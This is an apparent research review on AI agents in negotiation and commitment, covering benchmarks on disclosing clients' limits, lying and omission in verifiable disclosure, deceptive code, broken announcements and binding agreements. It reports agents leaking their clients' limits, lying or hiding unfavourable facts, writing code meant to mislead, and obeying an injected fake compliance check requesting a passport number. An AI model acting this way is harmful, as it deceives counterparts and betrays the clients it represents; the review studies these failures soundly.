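An agent that negotiates for someone usually knows the worst terms that person would accept. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often agents disclosed this limit and what the disclosure cost their clients. Seventeen open-weight models bargained over refunds, medical bills, deposits and second-hand sales for a simulated client. Each model played 1,435 scenarios, which combined 205 situations with seven bargaining tactics. The counterparty was a fixed program. If an agent disclosed its client's limit, the program offered exactly that amount and made no further concessions.

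The models disclosed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. All but the smallest model disclosed it more often than they accepted terms beyond it. One negotiation with a broadband company closed at a credit of 145 dollars after the agent asked for 165 and added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than 145.

To measure how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the agent's messages and changed nothing else. A simple rule-based agent that negotiated well secured 70 percent of the available gain without the sentence and none with it. Liu repeated the test with two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the sentence, and where the model hadn't already disclosed the limit, adding it lost them 30 and 32 percent of the available gain. The models also reached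 fewer deals when the sentence was added.

These losses depend on how Liu programmed the counterparty, which always exploits a limit it learns. Liu notes that language models in that role often fail to exploit the limit, so the figures are a worst case. The benchmark also leaves out the leading commercial models. It does show what an agent risks when it discloses a limit to a counterparty that hasn't bound itself.

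Instructions alone did not fix the problem. When Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a more protective set of instructions from an earlier benchmark, it breached its duties less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent. A software guard on the model's binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it didn't inspect messages. An owner who wants a dependable condition on disclosure probably has to enforce it outside the model.

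The client's limit in these negotiations was only a number the agent stated. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied what happens when the other side can check some facts. A sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of them checkable. A receiver could pay for a few checks before estimating all the facts. Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing.

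The researchers then replayed one pairing, a Grok 4.1 Fast sender with a GPT-5 mini receiver, under two extreme rules. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender lied much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this second rule. This matches the predictions of theories of verifiable disclosure, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

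Unraveling also requires the receiver to treat silence as bad news, and there is little sign that receivers did. In the main experiment with 24 facts, senders left out at least half of what mattered to them. At least three of the five receivers assumed on average that a missing fact was about as good as usual. They had some reason to, because stating even a favorable fact had a downside for the sender.

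### Reading and writing programs

A visible commitment gives protection only if the other side reads it correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

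Newer models probably do better, but one mistake in every six to eight readings is too many when a mistake permanently reveals a secret. The test was also easier than the real task in some ways, because the programs were written to play a game, not to hide a harmful clause from a reader, and the question concerned only one very simple opponent.

A hostile counterpart could also plant instructions in its code for the reader to follow. Liu tried a similar attack by placing instructions in the counterpart's messages, such as a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number. Agents complied in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that included the attack, depending on the model.

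In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that received each other's source code as input. The programs played ten moves of a Prisoner's Dilemma or of a coin-collecting game on a grid. The agents then studied the opposing program, rewrote their own and played again, for ten rounds in total. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

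The agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. But they did not score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers simulated competition among the three types in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-honest population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types.

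The programs used the opposing code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which needs no access to code. The experiment therefore shows that language models can write sensible cooperative programs, but provides less evidence about whether they can sustain cooperation that depends on reading a commitment.

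Lin and colleagues did not test this either. Their agents, based on o4-mini, solved the coordination games almost at once, but in the food-gathering game results varied widely between revisions, and some revisions produced code that wouldn't run. Both players always wanted the same outcome, so neither had a reason to deceive the other. Once written, the programs also don't respond to the opponent's code, even if that code changes.

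### Promises and binding agreements

Language models do not reliably do what they say they will when nothing forces them to. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents privately plan an action, publicly announce one and then act. They used three models and six games, in 126 combinations of game and group, and ran each combination 20 times, with ten rounds per run.

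GPT-5.2 went against its announcement 97 percent of the time in a game where five diners split the bill and each may order a cheap or an expensive meal, but 15 percent of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never went against its announcement in the effort game but did so 62 percent of the time in a game where one player has to volunteer for the group. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in another.

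Agents sometimes broke promises in ways that left everybody better off. For example, groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents announced that they would order expensive meals but nearly always ordered cheap ones. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds.

Binding agreements work much better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gave six models several ways to cooperate in four games where each player is tempted to free-ride. One was a mediator, which acts for every player that delegates to it and chooses its actions based on who has delegated. This is close to a commitment device. Another was a contract that imposes payments between players based on their actions. The agents proposed mediators or contracts, then voted on which to use.

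With no mechanism, the agents achieved on average 7 percent of the gain from full cooperation. They achieved 59 percent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70 percent with mediators and 80 percent with contracts. With mediators, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87 percent and the older GPT-4o 24 percent. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

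The agents voted on a device before they played, so they avoided the problem of incompatible devices. But three of the four games are symmetric, which makes an equal split an obvious choice, and every player knew every payoff. Voting on a device would be harder if the value of each proposal depended on private information. The experiment's software also enforced every agreement, so the agents never had to check that a commitment was real.

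### How people use proof and commitment

The most detailed evidence on combining proof with commitment comes from an experiment with people. Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 students in New York and paired them as senders and receivers. A computer drew one ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned 2 dollars for guessing the color, and the sender earned 2 dollars if the receiver guessed red.

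Before the draw, the sender publicly chose a rule for what to report about each color. The rule then applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent. Otherwise, the report was the one the sender had chosen privately after seeing the ball. Senders could lie in three of the six treatments. In the other three, they could only report the true color or send an empty message. Each student played 25 rounds in one treatment, and the analysis uses the last ten.

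The table shows how informative the senders were, measured as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make.

| | Rule applies 20% of the time | Rule applies 80% of the time | Rule always applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lying possible, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| No lying possible, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Lying possible, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
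| Lying possible, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Commitment changed how informative messages were in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. With full commitment, senders were predicted to convey the same amount of information whether or not they could lie, but those who couldn't lie conveyed far more.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to what they call commitment blindness: some senders chose their rule as if they could change it later. As a result, they revealed more than was good for them when they couldn't lie, and gave up the chance to make themselves believable when they could. Receivers did better, responding to the announced rule when it was binding and mostly ignoring it when it had only a one-in-five chance of applying.

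People can also see the value of refusing information. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of people two games and let each person choose whether to find out, at no cost, which one they would play. Before playing, each person learned whether the other had chosen to find out. The participants recognised that staying uninformed can make the other player more cooperative, and their choices were in line with what theory predicts for rational players.

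In *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), participants learned to make this kind of commitment, but only after a long time. One person demanded a share of a sum of money, and a second person then responded. If the second person sees the demand, the first can ask for nearly everything, because the second does best to accept what is left. The second person can remove that advantage by committing not to look at the demand.

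The results that follow from the payoffs seem most likely to carry over to AI agents. Anyone who loses by being caught in a lie has a reason to omit information instead, and the language models in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment left information out. Refusing to see a demand should protect any agent that can make the refusal credible, which is easier for software than for a person.

Slow learning and commitment blindness look more like human habits. An agent can compute the best rule, or use a device that someone else has designed and tested, without 25 rounds of practice. But language models have odd habits too, such as GPT-4o's random choices, so we can't assume they behave like the rational players in the theory. They may also share some human weaknesses. Fréchette and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were not suspicious enough of silence, and the language models that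 assumed missing facts were about average may have made a similar mistake.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to make an agent's disclosure depend on a verified commitment by its counterpart. Bottazzi and Park's design comes closest, because their agents disclose after seeing evidence that they are protected. But the evidence is about the machine, and the buyer's agent makes no commitment.

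*Information Bargaining* (2025) uses language models to study games in which a sender commits to a rule for disclosing information and the receiver also commits to a rule for acting on it. Its experiments in 87 settings support the idea that the sender's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal. But the researchers used only the two models out of five whose answers matched existing theory closely enough, so the results can't show whether language models in general behave as the theory assumes.

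Bates White's *Evidence Games* describes an experiment with people in which one person can commit to a reward for each possible piece of evidence before another decides what to show. This order suits conditional disclosure, but the commitment covers only the reward and doesn't rule out any harmful use of the evidence.

*MNC* (2026), short for Minimum-Necessary Communication, describes a system that checks each message an agent sends against a contract specifying the message's purpose, its recipient and the facts it may contain. For example, an agent arranging a meeting can tell the coordinator which time suits its user but not why the other times don't. The system enforces these conditions outside the language model, as Liu's results suggest is necessary. But it doesn't check whether the recipient has bound itself to use the information only for the specified purpose.

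A direct test could combine parts of these designs. An agent with a secret would read its counterpart's program before deciding what to disclose. In some runs the program would rule out harmful uses of the secret, and in others it would look similar but contain a clause that allows them. The researchers could measure how often the agent disclosed in each case, and whether counterparts learned to offer the protective version. The counterpart would have to be able to profit from the secret, like the one in Liu's benchmark, because otherwise an agent that disclosed to everyone would lose nothing.
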